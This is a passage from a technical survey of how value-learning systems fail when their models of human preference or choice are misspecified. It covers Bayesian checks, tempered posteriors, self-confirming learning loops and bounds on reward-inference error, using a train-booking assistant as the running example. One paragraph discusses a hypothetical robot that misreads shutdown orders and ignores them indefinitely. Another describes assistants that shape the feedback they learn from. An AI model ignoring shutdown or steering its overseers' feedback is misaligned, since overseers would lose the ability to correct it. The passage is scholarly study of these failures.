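Bengio and colleagues mention pretrained models as a way to supply prior knowledge. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and multiplying the probabilities of successive words gives the probability of any sentence, including any description of what someone wants. Like the universal prior, it assigns almost no objective a probability of exactly zero, but it gives more weight to things people say they want than to arbitrary short programs.

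This can make learning much faster. But suppose a language model assigns "wants quiet" a probability a thousand times lower than "wants speed", and the traveller in fact wants quiet. If "wants speed" predicts taking the fast train 80% of the time and "wants quiet" predicts 60%, and the traveller takes it 60% of the time, it would take about 66 journeys to overcome these odds.

Language models may also contain information about how people's values are related. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) argues that a learner can infer people's values from their other values as well as from their behaviour, because values have a rational structure that simple utility functions obscure. For example, a traveller who wants a quiet train so that she can work will probably want a desk in her hotel room. The paper is about Bayesian models of other minds, but a language model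 trained on people's explanations of their choices could supply many of these links between values.

The same text contains judgements about mistakes. People write that they smoke and wish they didn't, or that they booked the wrong train because of a confusing page. These judgements may be more useful than a longer list of objectives, because behaviour alone cannot supply the assumptions needed to separate values from biases. A learner that relies on them also inherits whatever assumptions the writers made.

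A system can use only the hypotheses it generates. One of the 2025 systems described earlier uses a language model to write 20 hypotheses about a person's preferences. If each were an independent draw, an objective with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being drawn would appear in the list only 2% of the time, and the system would need about 3,000 draws for a 95% chance of including it. An objective missing from the list has a prior of zero until the system changes the list, even if the language model would have recognised it if shown it.

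Recent evidence suggests that language models encode more about what matters to people than they list when asked. In the experiment on cover letters, the models' pairwise comparisons revealed the relevant features better than direct questions did. Designers may therefore find a broader set of features by having a model respond to particular cases than by asking it for a list. Neither approach is likely to reveal a feature that people care about but language models miss.

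Such an omission would be hard to notice in systems like AutoToM, where a language model supplies both the hypotheses and the likelihoods. If the model's outputs reflect the false assumption that travellers who pay more always want speed, it will tend to propose "wants speed" and also to treat an expensive ticket as evidence for it. Solomonoff's prior gives the true process a minimum weight, set by the length of a program for it. A language model has no such minimum, and may give almost no weight to a preference that many people have but few write about.

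## Checking fit and weakening the update

Any prior that a computer can use leaves some hypotheses out, and applying Bayes' rule does not reveal when a needed hypothesis is missing. A designer can test how well the whole class fits the observations, or give each observation less weight so that a wrong class does less damage.

### Testing a model from outside

Posterior probabilities add up to one whether the hypotheses fit well or badly. Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, compare this situation to a principal–agent problem in economics, in which someone relies on an agent they cannot fully monitor. The statistician is the principal, and the agent is an idealised Bayesian who is certain that the truth is in its hypothesis class. The statistician knows that it probably isn't, and so has to test the model by means the agent lacks.

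Their main tool is the posterior predictive check. The statistician draws a hypothesis from the posterior, simulates a data set of the same size as the real one, and repeats this many times. They then compare some feature T of the simulated data with the same feature of the real data:

p = P( T(simulated) > T(observed) | data )

If T measures poor fit, a very small p means that the fitted model almost never produces data that fit this badly. For example, the quiet-seeker took 60 fast trains in 100, while "values speed" predicted 80% and "values price" 30%. The booking assistant favours "values speed" by 6,200 to 1, so its simulations typically have about 80 fast trains. Only about one in 6,000 has 60 or fewer, and nearly all of those come from the rare draws of "values price". The check reveals the problem even when no one has a better hypothesis. Gelman and Shalizi point out that physicists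 likewise knew Newtonian physics had problems before they had relativity or quantum mechanics.

The result depends on the choice of T. Over 20 weeks, someone who takes the slow train only on Fridays takes 80 fast trains in 100, as "values speed" predicts, so a check on the total shows no misfit. A check on Fridays shows 20 slow trains where the model predicts four, an outcome with a probability of about one in a hundred trillion under the model. The total is also useless for testing a learner that allows every possible share, because the learner fits the share to the data and then simulates similar totals. Statisticians disagree about whether these checks have enough power. Gelman and Shalizi borrow the philosopher Deborah Mayo's idea of severity, which holds that passing a test is good evidence only if the test would probably have caught the error.

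With enough data, almost any model in social science fails some test, so Gelman and Shalizi look for errors that would invalidate a particular conclusion. In one study, Gelman and his colleagues used a model of American voting that assumed income had the same effect in every state, and graphs showed that it fit poorly. When they let the effect vary, they found that rich and poor voters differed much more in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. They made this change without calculating the probability that either model was true.

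Gelman and Shalizi warn that even a model that passes every check may contain quantities the data cannot identify. The traveller's values may be among them.

### Low rationality as a warning sign

A robot can also check its fit while it learns. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, have the robot infer β, the person's reliability in the Boltzmann-rational model, together with her objective:

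P(θ, β | d) ∝ P(d | θ, β) P(θ, β)

The robot infers a high β for an objective that explains her behaviour, because she looks nearly optimal under it, but if no objective on the list does, she looks erratic under all of them and the robot infers a low β for each. The weights in every objective must have the same overall size, since doubling them and halving β would leave the predictions unchanged.

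Twelve people guided a seven-jointed robot arm to carry a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot considered 19 weightings of three features: efficiency, distance from the table and distance from the laptop.

| Instruction to participants | On the robot's list? | Robot's inference |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the cup away from the laptop | Yes | Right objective with high β, from 10 of the 12 demonstrations |
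| Keep it away from your body | No | Low β for every objective |
| The same, from another starting position | No | "Avoid the laptop" with high β, from some demonstrations |
| Keep it close to the table | Yes | Unclear from one demonstration, right from all twelve |

The third row shows how a correlated feature can hide a missing one. From the new starting position, some paths that avoided the person's body also avoided the laptop. The fourth row shows that a low β can be a false alarm. By the robot's measure, the best path took the cup straight down to the table, but people lowered it gradually.

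In a later user study, twelve participants corrected the arm by pushing it as it moved. The robot compared each push with the gentlest push that would have had the same effect on the features in its model. A much less efficient push suggested that the person cared about something else, so the robot learned less from it. When the correction concerned a missing feature, this robot had significantly lower regret than one with a fixed β, although it still didn't learn what the person wanted. When the correction concerned a feature in the model, there was no significant difference. Participants also reported less unintended learning.

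Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish a missing objective from a wrong model of human choice. It can also misclassify a missing objective as ordinary carelessness. If the assistant infers β for the quiet-seeker, it finds that "values speed" with β = 0.41, instead of the usual 1.39, predicts her 60% share exactly, so she looks like a careless speed-seeker. This will happen more often as the hypothesis class becomes more flexible, and Bobu and colleagues recommend collecting more varied data.

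### Obeying before trusting the model

Milli and colleagues' robot obeys every order for a trial period and then tests its own model. The test relies on the fact that, after a single order, the maximum likelihood weights make that order the best action if any weights in the robot's class do. A robot that acts on these weights will therefore follow its first order unless no weights in its class make that order the best action.

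During the trial, the robot treats each order as if it were the first and checks whether its estimate would lead to the same action. If the actions differ too often, it keeps obeying permanently. For example, a robot that knows only the speeds of ten trains can explain a traveller's order to take the fastest or the slowest, but no weight on speed can explain an order to take the third fastest.

Milli and colleagues simulated a noisily rational human with ten possible actions and ten features that mattered. A robot that lacked some features could do worse than one that always obeyed. A trial of ten orders improved its results, and when no features were missing, the robot did as well with the trial as without it. Adding irrelevant features made robots more obedient without lowering their eventual performance, so Milli and colleagues advise designers to include too many features rather than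 too few.

However, that advice weakens the test. If nine features vary freely across ten trains, then for each train, some set of weights makes it the best. The robot can then justify any order, and it will pass the test even if a tenth feature is missing. The test also doesn't work for a robot that acts on its posterior mean, because a strong prior can make that robot reject an order that its hypothesis class could justify.

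The test catches only some errors, because it examines orders as the robot represents them. Carey's hypothetical robot, which confuses a good action with a bad one, would pass. If the good action is shutting down, that robot could ignore shutdown orders indefinitely. Bobu and colleagues' method has the same weakness, since a robot that misreads a person's action will also misjudge how well it can explain that action.

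### Giving the data less weight

Since no test catches every error, a learner could also update more cautiously. A generalised posterior raises the likelihood to a power w, which statisticians call the learning rate:

P_w(θ | d) ∝ P(θ) P(d | θ)^w

Setting w = 1 gives Bayes' rule, and w = 0 leaves the prior unchanged. With w = 0.4, the quiet-seeker's 100 journeys favour "values speed" by 33 to 1 instead of 6,200 to 1. With the flight values used earlier, this raises the expected gain of asking her from 0.0013 to 0.24. But after 250 journeys with the same share of fast trains, the odds are back to 6,200 to 1. A constant w multiplies every log-likelihood by the same number, so the pseudo-true hypothesis stays the same and the learner takes longer to become certain of it.

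The right w depends on the true process, which nobody knows. Grünwald and van Ommen's SafeBayes, from *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, chooses it from the data by minimising

L(w) = Σ E[ −ln P(xᵢ | θ) ]

where θ comes from the generalised posterior based on the observations before xᵢ. SafeBayes goes through the data in order for each candidate w, scores the hypotheses that the learner would have believed at each point, and picks the w with the lowest total loss. In the regression failure described earlier, the mixture predicted well while the individual hypotheses were badly wrong. SafeBayes averages the losses of individual hypotheses, so a good mixture cannot hide them. In one case with 100 data points, about half of them exactly at the origin, it chose a w of about 0.4 and predicted well where ordinary Bayes overfitted.

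SafeBayes would not help the quiet-seeker. "Values speed" predicts her journeys better than "values price", and ordinary Bayes concentrates on it fastest, so the expected loss is lowest at w = 1.

Wu and Martin (2020) tested SafeBayes and three other methods in *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference*. In one simulation, as with the hotel ratings, the model assumed the wrong amount of noise. As the mismatch grew, SafeBayes's 95% intervals contained the true mean less often. The most reliable method overall, generalised posterior calibration, resamples the data and adjusts w until 95% of the resulting intervals contain the original estimate. For the hotel ratings, the ideal w is about 0.17, which gives the same interval as the sandwich formula and so still excludes the hotel's true value.

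### Coarsening and bagging

Jeffrey Miller and David Dunson proposed coarsening, which, as Jewson explains, conditions on the model producing data close to the observed data rather than exactly those data. One common version roughly amounts to setting w = α/(α + n) after n observations. The data then never count for more than α observations, which limits how confident the learner can become.

Bagging takes many random samples from the data, with replacement, computes a posterior from each and averages them. Fan, Ohn and colleagues (2025), in *Variational bagging*, report that if each sample is as large as the original data set, the variance of the averaged posterior approaches

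V⁻¹ / n + V⁻¹ J V⁻¹ / n

The first term is the ordinary posterior variance and the second is the sandwich variance, so the result tends to be cautious. The centre is still the pseudo-true value. Computing an exact posterior for every sample can be very slow, so Fan and colleagues use a faster approximation that normally ignores correlations between parameters. Bagging recovers much of that information.

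The table compares these methods for the quiet-seeker, with α = 50 for coarsening.

| Method | Odds for speed, 60 fast in 100 | Gain from asking | Odds for speed, 600 fast in 1,000 | Gain from asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bayes | 6,200 to 1 | 0.0013 | 10³⁸ to 1 | About 0 |
| Constant w = 0.4 | 33 to 1 | 0.24 | 10¹⁵ to 1 | About 0 |
| Coarsening | 18 to 1 | 0.41 | 64 to 1 | 0.12 |
| Bagging | 3.7 to 1 | 1.7 | 170 to 1 | 0.05 |

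After 100 journeys, bagging does best because "values price" comes out more likely in nearly a quarter of the samples. Its advantage fades as the data accumulate, while coarsening never lets the odds here exceed 79 to 1. Coarsening still allows confidence when it is justified. A traveller who really does value speed and takes 80 fast trains in 100 produces odds of more than 50 million to 1, so the assistant has almost no reason to ask her questions.

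This makes coarsening attractive for a machine supposed to defer to people, although the designer still has to choose α. Neither method would help the money-saver with the misleading page, who takes the fast train 70% of the time when the assistant's hypotheses predict 80% and 20%. Her slow journeys are evidence against "save time", the wrong objective, but she makes more than twice as many fast ones, so even with coarsening the odds for "save time" rise towards a trillion to one.

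### Changing the loss

To change where beliefs settle, the learner needs a different measure of fit. Loss-based updating replaces the negative log-likelihood with another loss ℓ:

P(θ | d) ∝ P(θ) exp(−w ℓ(d, θ))

Jewson notes that rescaling the loss affects only the learner's confidence, while a different loss can change the pseudo-true value. In the hotel example, a loss that stops growing for extreme ratings would let the assistant ignore the low ratings that the traveller gave after a late train. But if the low ratings came from stays when the heating failed, ignoring them would overstate the hotel's value. Choosing a loss therefore means assuming which feedback is mistaken, and the assistant cannot check that assumption from the ratings alone.

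*Robust Bayesian Inference via Variational Approximations of Generalized Rho-Posteriors* (Khribch and Alquier, 2026) gives an example of how fragile maximum likelihood can be. Nearly all of n observations lie between 0 and 0.1, but on average two lie between 0.1 and 0.9. The learner considers only uniform distributions from 0 to some limit. A limit of 0.1 describes the data almost perfectly, yet maximum likelihood sets the limit at the largest observation, because any lower limit would give that observation a probability of zero.

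Their method compares hypotheses in pairs. If x is the ratio of the probabilities that two hypotheses give to an observation, the comparison adds

ψ(x) = (√x − 1) / (√x + 1)

When x is close to 1, this is about a quarter of the log-likelihood ratio, but it is always between −1 and 1, so no single observation can rule out a hypothesis. An earlier method compared each hypothesis with its strongest rival, which was too hard to compute, so Khribch and Alquier use a smooth average over rivals. They prove that the error is at most a multiple of the distance from the truth to the best hypothesis in the class, plus a term for the complexity of the class. This distance is between distributions of data, so a small error does not guarantee that the learner has found the right values.

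None of these methods can supply a missing objective, but a well-chosen loss can sometimes make a complete model unnecessary. Wu and Martin consider how much a medical measure such as blood pressure must improve before patients feel better. They first estimated this threshold with a logistic model whose curve had the wrong shape. When the misspecification was more severe, the intervals were poor whichever method they used to choose w. They then replaced the model with a loss that counts the patients on the wrong side of the threshold. With generalised posterior calibration, the 95% intervals contained the true threshold about 95% of the time. With SafeBayes, w was too large and the intervals were sometimes far too narrow.

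This worked because the patients had reported whether they felt better, so the data included the quantity that mattered. To calibrate the booking assistant in the same way, someone would need to know what a sample of bookings was really worth to the traveller. The closest substitute may be a small set of her careful judgements, but any systematic error in them would carry over into the calibration.

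## When the learner's own choices produce its data

A booking assistant that only watches a traveller choose trains sees the same journeys whatever it believes, but if it books the trains itself and learns from her reactions, its beliefs determine which evidence it collects. The earlier result that beliefs settle on the hypothesis with the smallest KL divergence from the truth assumed one fixed source of data. That assumption fails when the assistant does the booking, because the data change whenever its beliefs change.

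### A wrong belief that confirms itself

Suppose the assistant considers two hypotheses, that the traveller values speed and that she values price. After each journey, she reports whether she was satisfied. In fact she values quiet. The fast train is fairly quiet and the slow train is very quiet.

| Train booked | Satisfaction if she values speed | Satisfaction if she values price | True satisfaction |
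|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 80% | 20% | 70% |
| Slow | 20% | 80% | 90% |

Fast journeys satisfy her 70% of the time, which is closer to the 80% that "values speed" predicts. Slow journeys favour "values price" for the same reason. Each belief therefore leads to bookings that support it.

Suppose the assistant starts with slightly more than even odds on "values speed" and always books the train it expects her to prefer. A satisfying fast journey multiplies the odds by four, and an unsatisfying one divides them by four. The odds never fall below even with probability 4/7. If they do, the assistant switches to slow trains, and the chance that those results ever switch it back is 1/9. The probability p that it ends up booking fast trains for ever satisfies

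p = 4/7 + (3/7) × (1/9) × p

which gives p = 0.6. An assistant that alternated between the trains would settle on "values price" and then book the slow train. That belief is also wrong, but the booking is the better one.

Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, give a general definition of such resting points. Let σ(a) be how often the learner takes action a, Q(·|a) the true distribution of what it then observes, and Q_θ(·|a) the distribution that hypothesis θ predicts. The misfit of θ is

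K(σ, θ) = Σ σ(a) KL( Q(·|a) ‖ Q_θ(·|a) )

The strategy σ is a Berk–Nash equilibrium if every action it uses is optimal under some belief that gives all its probability to hypotheses minimising K(σ, θ). Always booking fast while believing "values speed" and always booking slow while believing "values price" are both equilibria. Actions that the learner never takes have zero weight in K, so a hypothesis can be badly wrong about them without increasing K.

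Esponda and Pouzo prove that at least one equilibrium exists when there are finitely many actions and outcomes, although it may require the learner to randomise. Behaviour may never converge, but they also prove that if it does, and some further conditions hold, it converges to a Berk–Nash equilibrium.

### Actions that undermine the belief behind them

In 1991 the economist Yaw Nyarko described a seller who alternates forever between a low and a high price. The seller assumes that customers are equally sensitive to price at every price level, but they are more sensitive at high prices. Customers seem insensitive at the low price, so the seller raises it, then finds that they seem sensitive at the high price and lowers it again.

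*Active learning with a misspecified prior* (Fudenberg, Romanyuk and Strack, 2017) adds a middle price. The figures below are normalised average profits.

| Price | Profit if customers are insensitive | Profit if customers are sensitive | True profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1 | −3 | −1.3 |
| Middle | 0 | 0 | −0.3 |
| Low | −3 | 1 | −1.3 |

A seller who thinks customers are insensitive charges the high price and earns −1.3 on average. This is closer to the −3 predicted by the rival hypothesis than to the 1 the seller expected, so it favours the rival. A seller who holds the rival belief charges the low price, and the resulting profits favour the first hypothesis. The middle price provides no evidence for either hypothesis over the other, because both predict the same profit.

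A seller who cares only about current profit chooses the middle price whenever they give each hypothesis a probability between 1/4 and 3/4, and then stays there because that price produces no further evidence. A patient seller expects information to raise later profits, so they never choose the middle price and cycle between the other two for ever. A seller is patient enough to do this if their discount rate is below 6/σ², where σ measures how much profits fluctuate.

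The middle price is the best of the three, so the patient seller does worse. With a correct model, a patient enough seller would eventually find the best price. To the objection that the seller would notice the cycling and question the model, Fudenberg and colleagues reply that every sequence of profits is possible under the seller's model, and that their analysis can also describe what happens before someone tests the model and rejects it.

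*Limit Points of Endogenous Misspecified Learning* (Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack, 2021) shows that if learning settles, it can only settle on a "uniform" Berk–Nash equilibrium, in which the action is optimal whichever of the best-fitting hypotheses the learner believes.

### Learning that leads away from the best action

Beliefs can also converge steadily on something worse than the starting point. Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack (2018), in *Unrealistic Expectations and Misguided Learning*, study an agent who overrates their own ability and uses results to learn about something else. In one application, the agent is unsure how kind their partner is. The partner's behaviour towards the agent averages

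a + φ − L(e − φ)

where a is the agent's attractiveness or talent, φ is the partner's kindness, e is how deferential the agent is, and L is the loss from misjudging how deferential to be.

Suppose a and φ are both 0, but the agent is certain that a is 1. For illustration, let L(x) be 0.8|x|. The agent starts with the best action, e = 0, and expects an average of 1 but gets 0. The value of φ that explains this shortfall is about −0.56. If the agent could not change their behaviour, the error would not grow and would do no harm.

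But the agent responds to the supposedly unkind partner by being more assertive, with e = −0.56. The partner's behaviour falls to −0.44, which the agent explains by lowering φ to about −1.05. The process continues until both φ and e reach −5. The agent then expects an average of 1 − 5 = −4 and gets it. An overestimate of 1 has produced a permanent loss of 4, and a check on average outcomes would not reveal the error.

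Heidhues and colleagues call this self-defeating learning. Increasing the loss from a wrong action makes the problem worse. If L(x) were only 0.5|x|, the belief would stop at −2. Underconfidence is much less harmful. An agent who believes that a is −1 is pleasantly surprised and becomes too deferential, but the resulting loss makes the partner seem less kind and pulls the belief back. With the original loss function, φ stops at 0.56 and the loss is 0.44.

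The spiral occurs only when the best action depends much less on ability than on the unknown quantity, or depends on them in opposite directions. If only their sum mattered, as when a team's output depends on its total talent, the agent's two errors would cancel and the action would end up optimal. In that case it helps that the data cannot separate the two quantities. The laboratory study *Experimental Evidence on Misguided Learning* supports the theory. Letting overconfident people experiment and gather new information did not correct their beliefs, and sometimes made those beliefs less accurate.

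### Regret under wrong models and wrong priors

One way to avoid getting stuck is to keep experimenting, as Thompson sampling does by acting on a hypothesis drawn afresh from the posterior before each choice. Researchers judge such methods by their regret, the total reward lost by not always taking the best action a*:

Regret = Σ [ r(a*) − r(aₜ) ]

Here r(a) is the true average reward of action a, and the sum runs over the actions aₜ that the learner takes.

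In *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification*, Dai, Chen and Qian (2026) work out how Thompson sampling behaves when there are two actions and two hypotheses, each recommending a different action.

| Regime | Hypothesis favoured by each action's results | Long-run beliefs | Average regret per choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-confirming | The one that recommends that action | Settle on either, partly by chance | Zero or the full gap between the actions |
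| Uniform dominance | The same one for both actions | Settle on that hypothesis | Zero if it recommends the better action |
| Self-defeating | The one that recommends the other action | Fluctuate for ever | Part of the gap |

"Self-defeating" here refers to cycling, not to the spiral that Heidhues and colleagues describe.

The quiet-seeker's assistant is in the self-confirming regime. If it starts at about even odds and uses Thompson sampling, its chance of ending up with the fast train falls from 60% to about 27%. When it does end up with the fast train, it loses 0.2 satisfied journeys per trip forever. Experimenting at a fixed rate may not be enough either. The slow train has to make up more than a third of bookings before the evidence as a whole favours "values price", so an assistant that tried it on one journey in ten could stay convinced that she values speed.

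Now suppose both trains have noisy outcomes, and she is satisfied with 40% of fast journeys and 30% of slow ones. Whichever train the assistant recommends, she is satisfied less often than it expected, so its beliefs cycle. In the long run it books the fast train two thirds of the time, which yields about 0.03 fewer satisfied journeys per trip than always booking the fast train. This is arguably the better failure for a machine that is supposed to defer to people, because the assistant repeatedly becomes uncertain again and so has a reason to ask her what she wants.

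Dai and colleagues find that the direction of an error can determine which of these outcomes occurs. In their pricing example, a seller who overestimates how sensitive customers are to price may settle on one price, while one who underestimates it may cycle. They also argue that a learner with more hypotheses is less likely to fluctuate among all of them permanently, so a learner with a long list should usually end up with one or a few.

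These results concern wrong models of what each action produces. If only the prior is wrong, the damage is limited. Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, compare Thompson sampling under a wrong prior with the same method under the true one. Over H choices, the expected rewards differ by at most

2H² × ε × B

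where ε is the total variation distance between the priors and B is the largest possible gap between two actions' average rewards. At each step, the wrong prior changes the probability of the next action by at most 2ε on average. Over H steps, the two learners' histories therefore differ with probability at most 2Hε, and a different history can cost at most H × B.

With satisfaction scored as 0 or 1 and ε = 0.001, the bound is 0.2 satisfied journeys in 10 and 20 in 100. At 500 journeys it reaches 500, which is every journey, so it guarantees nothing. Simchowitz and colleagues show that the H² factor is unavoidable in the worst case. The bound is most useful for short interactions, such as when a news site has a few chances to interest a new reader.

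The bound holds even if the prior omits some objectives. If one traveller in a thousand has an omitted objective and the other weights are right, ε is 0.001. But the guarantee is an average over travellers, and a traveller whose objective is missing may get bad bookings every time. The guarantee also assumes that the learner observes the reward itself, whereas a value learner sees only feedback about it. It does not cover an assistant that always takes the action with the highest expected value, because a tiny change in belief can reverse that choice.

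Weakening the update is not always the right response to misspecification. In *Priors Matter*, van der Vaart, Yorke-Smith and Spaan (2025) used a Bayesian method to train neural networks to play simple video games, and found that making the posterior artificially more confident improved performance. Their tests showed that the usual bell-shaped assumptions about network weights and prediction errors were wrong, and a prior with heavier tails worked better.

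### Choosing questions with a wrong model

A value learner can choose its questions as well as its actions. Under the standard Bayesian rule, it asks the question with the highest expected information gain, meaning the one whose answer it expects to reduce its uncertainty most. The learner calculates this from its own model, so a wrong model can distort both which question it asks and how it interprets the answer.

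Suppose saving x hours, for x between 0 and 1, is worth x² to a traveller, but her assistant assumes it is worth βx. The assistant learns β from her noisy ratings of journeys. Under its model, a question about a full hour is always the most informative, because the answer depends more on β when x is larger. It therefore asks only about full hours and settles on β = 1. Questions spread evenly over the range would have led to β = 0.75.

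| Questions | Estimated value of half an hour | True value | Mean squared error over the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly | 0.375 | 0.25 | 0.0125 |
| Most informative | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.033 |

Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias*, studied this problem in simulations. The bias grew as the model became more wrong and shrank when the model assumed noisier observations. In linear models with known noise, the best next question does not depend on earlier answers, so even very surprising answers would never lead the assistant to ask about half an hour. Sloman and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulated preference-learning experiment with a nonlinear model.

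Other simulations of preference learning had similar results. In *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024), questions chosen by the learner lost their advantage over random ones as the simulated person's preferences moved further from the learner's model, and sometimes did worse. When features were missing, accuracy fell for every method. *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) reports that even with well-chosen questions, a linear reward model stalled at an error above 10% because its hypothesis class was too narrow, while a more flexible model kept improving.

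One remedy is to correct the beliefs that guide the robot's questions. A robot that starts from flawed demonstrations can waste its early questions undoing the errors those demonstrations caused. Merker and colleagues therefore discard only what the robot inferred about features the person seems to have neglected, and they hold the weights on apparently irrelevant features near zero. The robot also tells the person which features to focus on. In a user study, both changes improved the inferred rewards, and combining them worked better than using either alone.

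This relies on the robot sorting the features correctly. When it asks someone to focus on the neglected features, it models the answer as depending only on those features. If it has wrongly classed quiet as irrelevant, the person's answers cannot correct that mistake.

*Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* (Barlas, Sloman and Kaski, 2025) replaces the likelihood with a more robust loss, both when choosing experiments and when learning from them. In one test, a learner had to locate two hidden signal sources from measurements that were sometimes corrupted. The standard method explored poorly and failed to find both, while the robust one succeeded. Across the paper's tests, the robust method did about as well as the standard one when the model was right and usually better when it was wrong. The errors studied were outliers and wrong assumptions about noise. If the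 model instead lacks an objective, the surprising answers that such a method discounts might be the best evidence of the omission.

### Influencing the person who gives the feedback

The simulations of question choice model preference learning directly. The work on lock-in, cycling and spirals mostly concerns sellers, managers and abstract choices between actions, so applying it to a machine that influences the people it learns from is an extrapolation.

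A learner can misjudge its own influence. In one of Esponda and Pouzo's examples, an instructor praises good performances and criticises bad ones, although neither response affects the next performance. Performances vary at random, so a better one usually follows a bad one. If the instructor criticises everything below average and praises the rest, criticised students improve by about 0.8 standard deviations on average, and praised students decline by as much. An instructor who ignores this regression to the mean concludes that criticism works and uses it too much. Similarly, an assistant that becomes pushier after each poor rating could credit its pushiness when the ratings recover.

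An assistant can also cause the behaviour it treats as evidence. Suppose the money-saver still often takes the first train on the page, but the assistant now chooses the order. It lists fast trains first when it thinks she wants to save time, and slow trains first otherwise. She takes the fast train 70% of the time when fast trains are listed first and, say, 10% of the time when slow trains are. The assistant's two hypotheses still predict that she takes it 80% and 20% of the time, whatever the order.

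These numbers give the same calculation as before, so an assistant that starts just above even odds on "save time" has a 60% chance of becoming permanently convinced of it. Randomizing the order would break the loop. She would then take the fast train 40% of the time, which is closer to 20% than to 80% in KL divergence, so the assistant would learn that she wants to save money even though its model still ignored the effect of the page.

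## How modelling error becomes error about value

The misleading page fooled the booking assistant because it changed the traveller's choices a great deal. A smaller error in the model of human choice might make the inferred values only slightly wrong, or it might still make them completely wrong. Two groups of researchers have proved theorems that seem to support opposite conclusions.

### Tiny changes to the human model

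Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, study a learner that picks the reward parameters θ̃ that make a person's choices most probable under its model of that person. The true parameters θ* are the ones it would find with a correct model. They measure error in the inferred reward by the squared distance ‖θ̃ − θ*‖², and error in the human model by the KL divergence of the model's choice probabilities from the person's.

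Their first theorem applies when actions vary continuously. For any data set and any assumed model, they construct a person whose choices are as close as you like to the model's predictions in every situation, but the squared error in the inferred values is still more than half the largest possible squared distance. The observed actions are also the ones this person is most likely to take.

In their example, a person chooses a number between 0 and 1, and θ determines whether high or low numbers are better. The learner sees the person choose 1 once and infers that θ is close to 1. But suppose the person is noisily rational except that, when θ is almost 0, she overrates a tiny interval around 1 by a factor of a billion. The true θ is then close to 0. If the interval is a trillionth wide, she chooses a number inside it less than one time in a thousand, so the KL divergence is below 0.01.

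The constant in the theorem is slightly too high. If the inferred value lies in the middle of a one-dimensional range, no other value is more than half the range away, so the squared error is at most a quarter of the maximum, which is still very large. As with the brittleness theorems, someone has to design the bias after seeing the data, and Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice. The construction also fails when there are only a few options, because making one far more probable would visibly change the person's behaviour.

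### A condition that keeps errors in proportion

Their second theorem assumes strong log-concavity. This means that the logarithm of each action's probability, plotted against the reward parameters, curves downwards everywhere at least as sharply as a parabola with curvature c. Under this assumption,

E[ ‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ] ≤ (2/c) × E[ KL(person ‖ model) ]

The average on the left is over data sets, and the one on the right is over the situations the person encounters.

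With unlimited data, the bound follows in three steps. Let L(θ) be the average log-probability that the model gives to her choices.

1. L is highest at θ̃, so the curvature makes L(θ*) lower than L(θ̃) by at least (c/2)‖θ̃ − θ*‖².
2. No model can predict her choices better on average than her own choice probabilities do, so L(θ̃) cannot exceed the score of a perfect model.
3. The perfect model's score exceeds L(θ*) by exactly the KL divergence, which must therefore be at least (c/2)‖θ̃ − θ*‖².

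Hong and colleagues assume log-concavity for both the person and the model in every situation. This argument requires it only for the model and only on average across situations, which a designer is more likely to be able to check.

Suppose the fast train is worth θ more to a traveller than the slow one, where θ is between −2 and 2. The assistant assumes she is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, so c is about 0.105 and 2/c is about 19. The true θ is 1, but the booking page lists fast trains first, which makes them seem slightly better than they are.

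| Boost from the page | Inferred θ | Squared error | KL divergence | Upper bound on squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.04 | 0.0037 | 0.07 |
| 0.4 | 1.4 | 0.16 | 0.0137 | 0.26 |

Doubling the boost doubles the error in θ and roughly quadruples the KL divergence. The guarantee is weaker for people with strong preferences, because someone who almost always takes the same train reveals little about how much she prefers it. If θ could be anywhere between −5 and 5, 2/c would be about 300.

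Hong and colleagues also bound the KL divergence for two particular biases. If a person discounts the future too heavily, the bound is proportional to the error in her discount factor, the number that multiplies a reward for each further step of delay. If she misjudges the effects of her actions, the bound is proportional to the error in the probabilities she assigns to their outcomes. These bounds show that small biases have small effects on behaviour, but they can be very loose. With five actions, rewards of up to 3 and discount factors of 0.97 and 0.98, the bound is 500. For comparison, the divergence between taking the fast train 80% of the time and taking it 20% of the time is 0.83.

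### Tests with simulated and human demonstrators

Hong and colleagues first tested this in three small gridworlds. An agent could walk to a goal worth 3, past lava that would trap it, or stop at a nearer point worth 1. It moved in an unintended direction 30% of the time. The learner was given everything except the value of the goal. Some simulated demonstrators underestimated the chance of an unintended move, and others were short-sighted. In both cases, the error in the inferred value increased with the KL divergence, but less than proportionally. The size of the bias predicted the error less well, because the same bias changed behaviour more in one grid than in the others.

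The same pattern appeared in Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player lands a spacecraft on a pad. The learner had to infer the pad's horizontal position. Some demonstrators misjudged how strongly the engines pushed the craft sideways, and others were still learning the game.

The researchers then collected games from ten people and trained a program to imitate them. People tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The learner began with a model of a near-optimal player, and the researchers gradually mixed in the imitation program. As the model became more accurate, the inferred position did too, with no sudden jumps.

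This is encouraging evidence about ordinary biases, but it comes from easy inference problems in which each learner estimated a single number. The human test also covered only one path from a wrong model to the right one, and its "true" human was a program fitted to the pooled games of all ten players.

### Measuring error by how plans are ranked

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask a different question. Let g be the way a person really turns a reward function into behaviour, and f the way the learner thinks she does. The learner sees her complete behaviour g(R₂), where R₂ is her true reward function, and infers some R₁ that explains it. The learner's model is robust if

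f(R₁) = g(R₂) implies that R₁ and R₂ are equivalent

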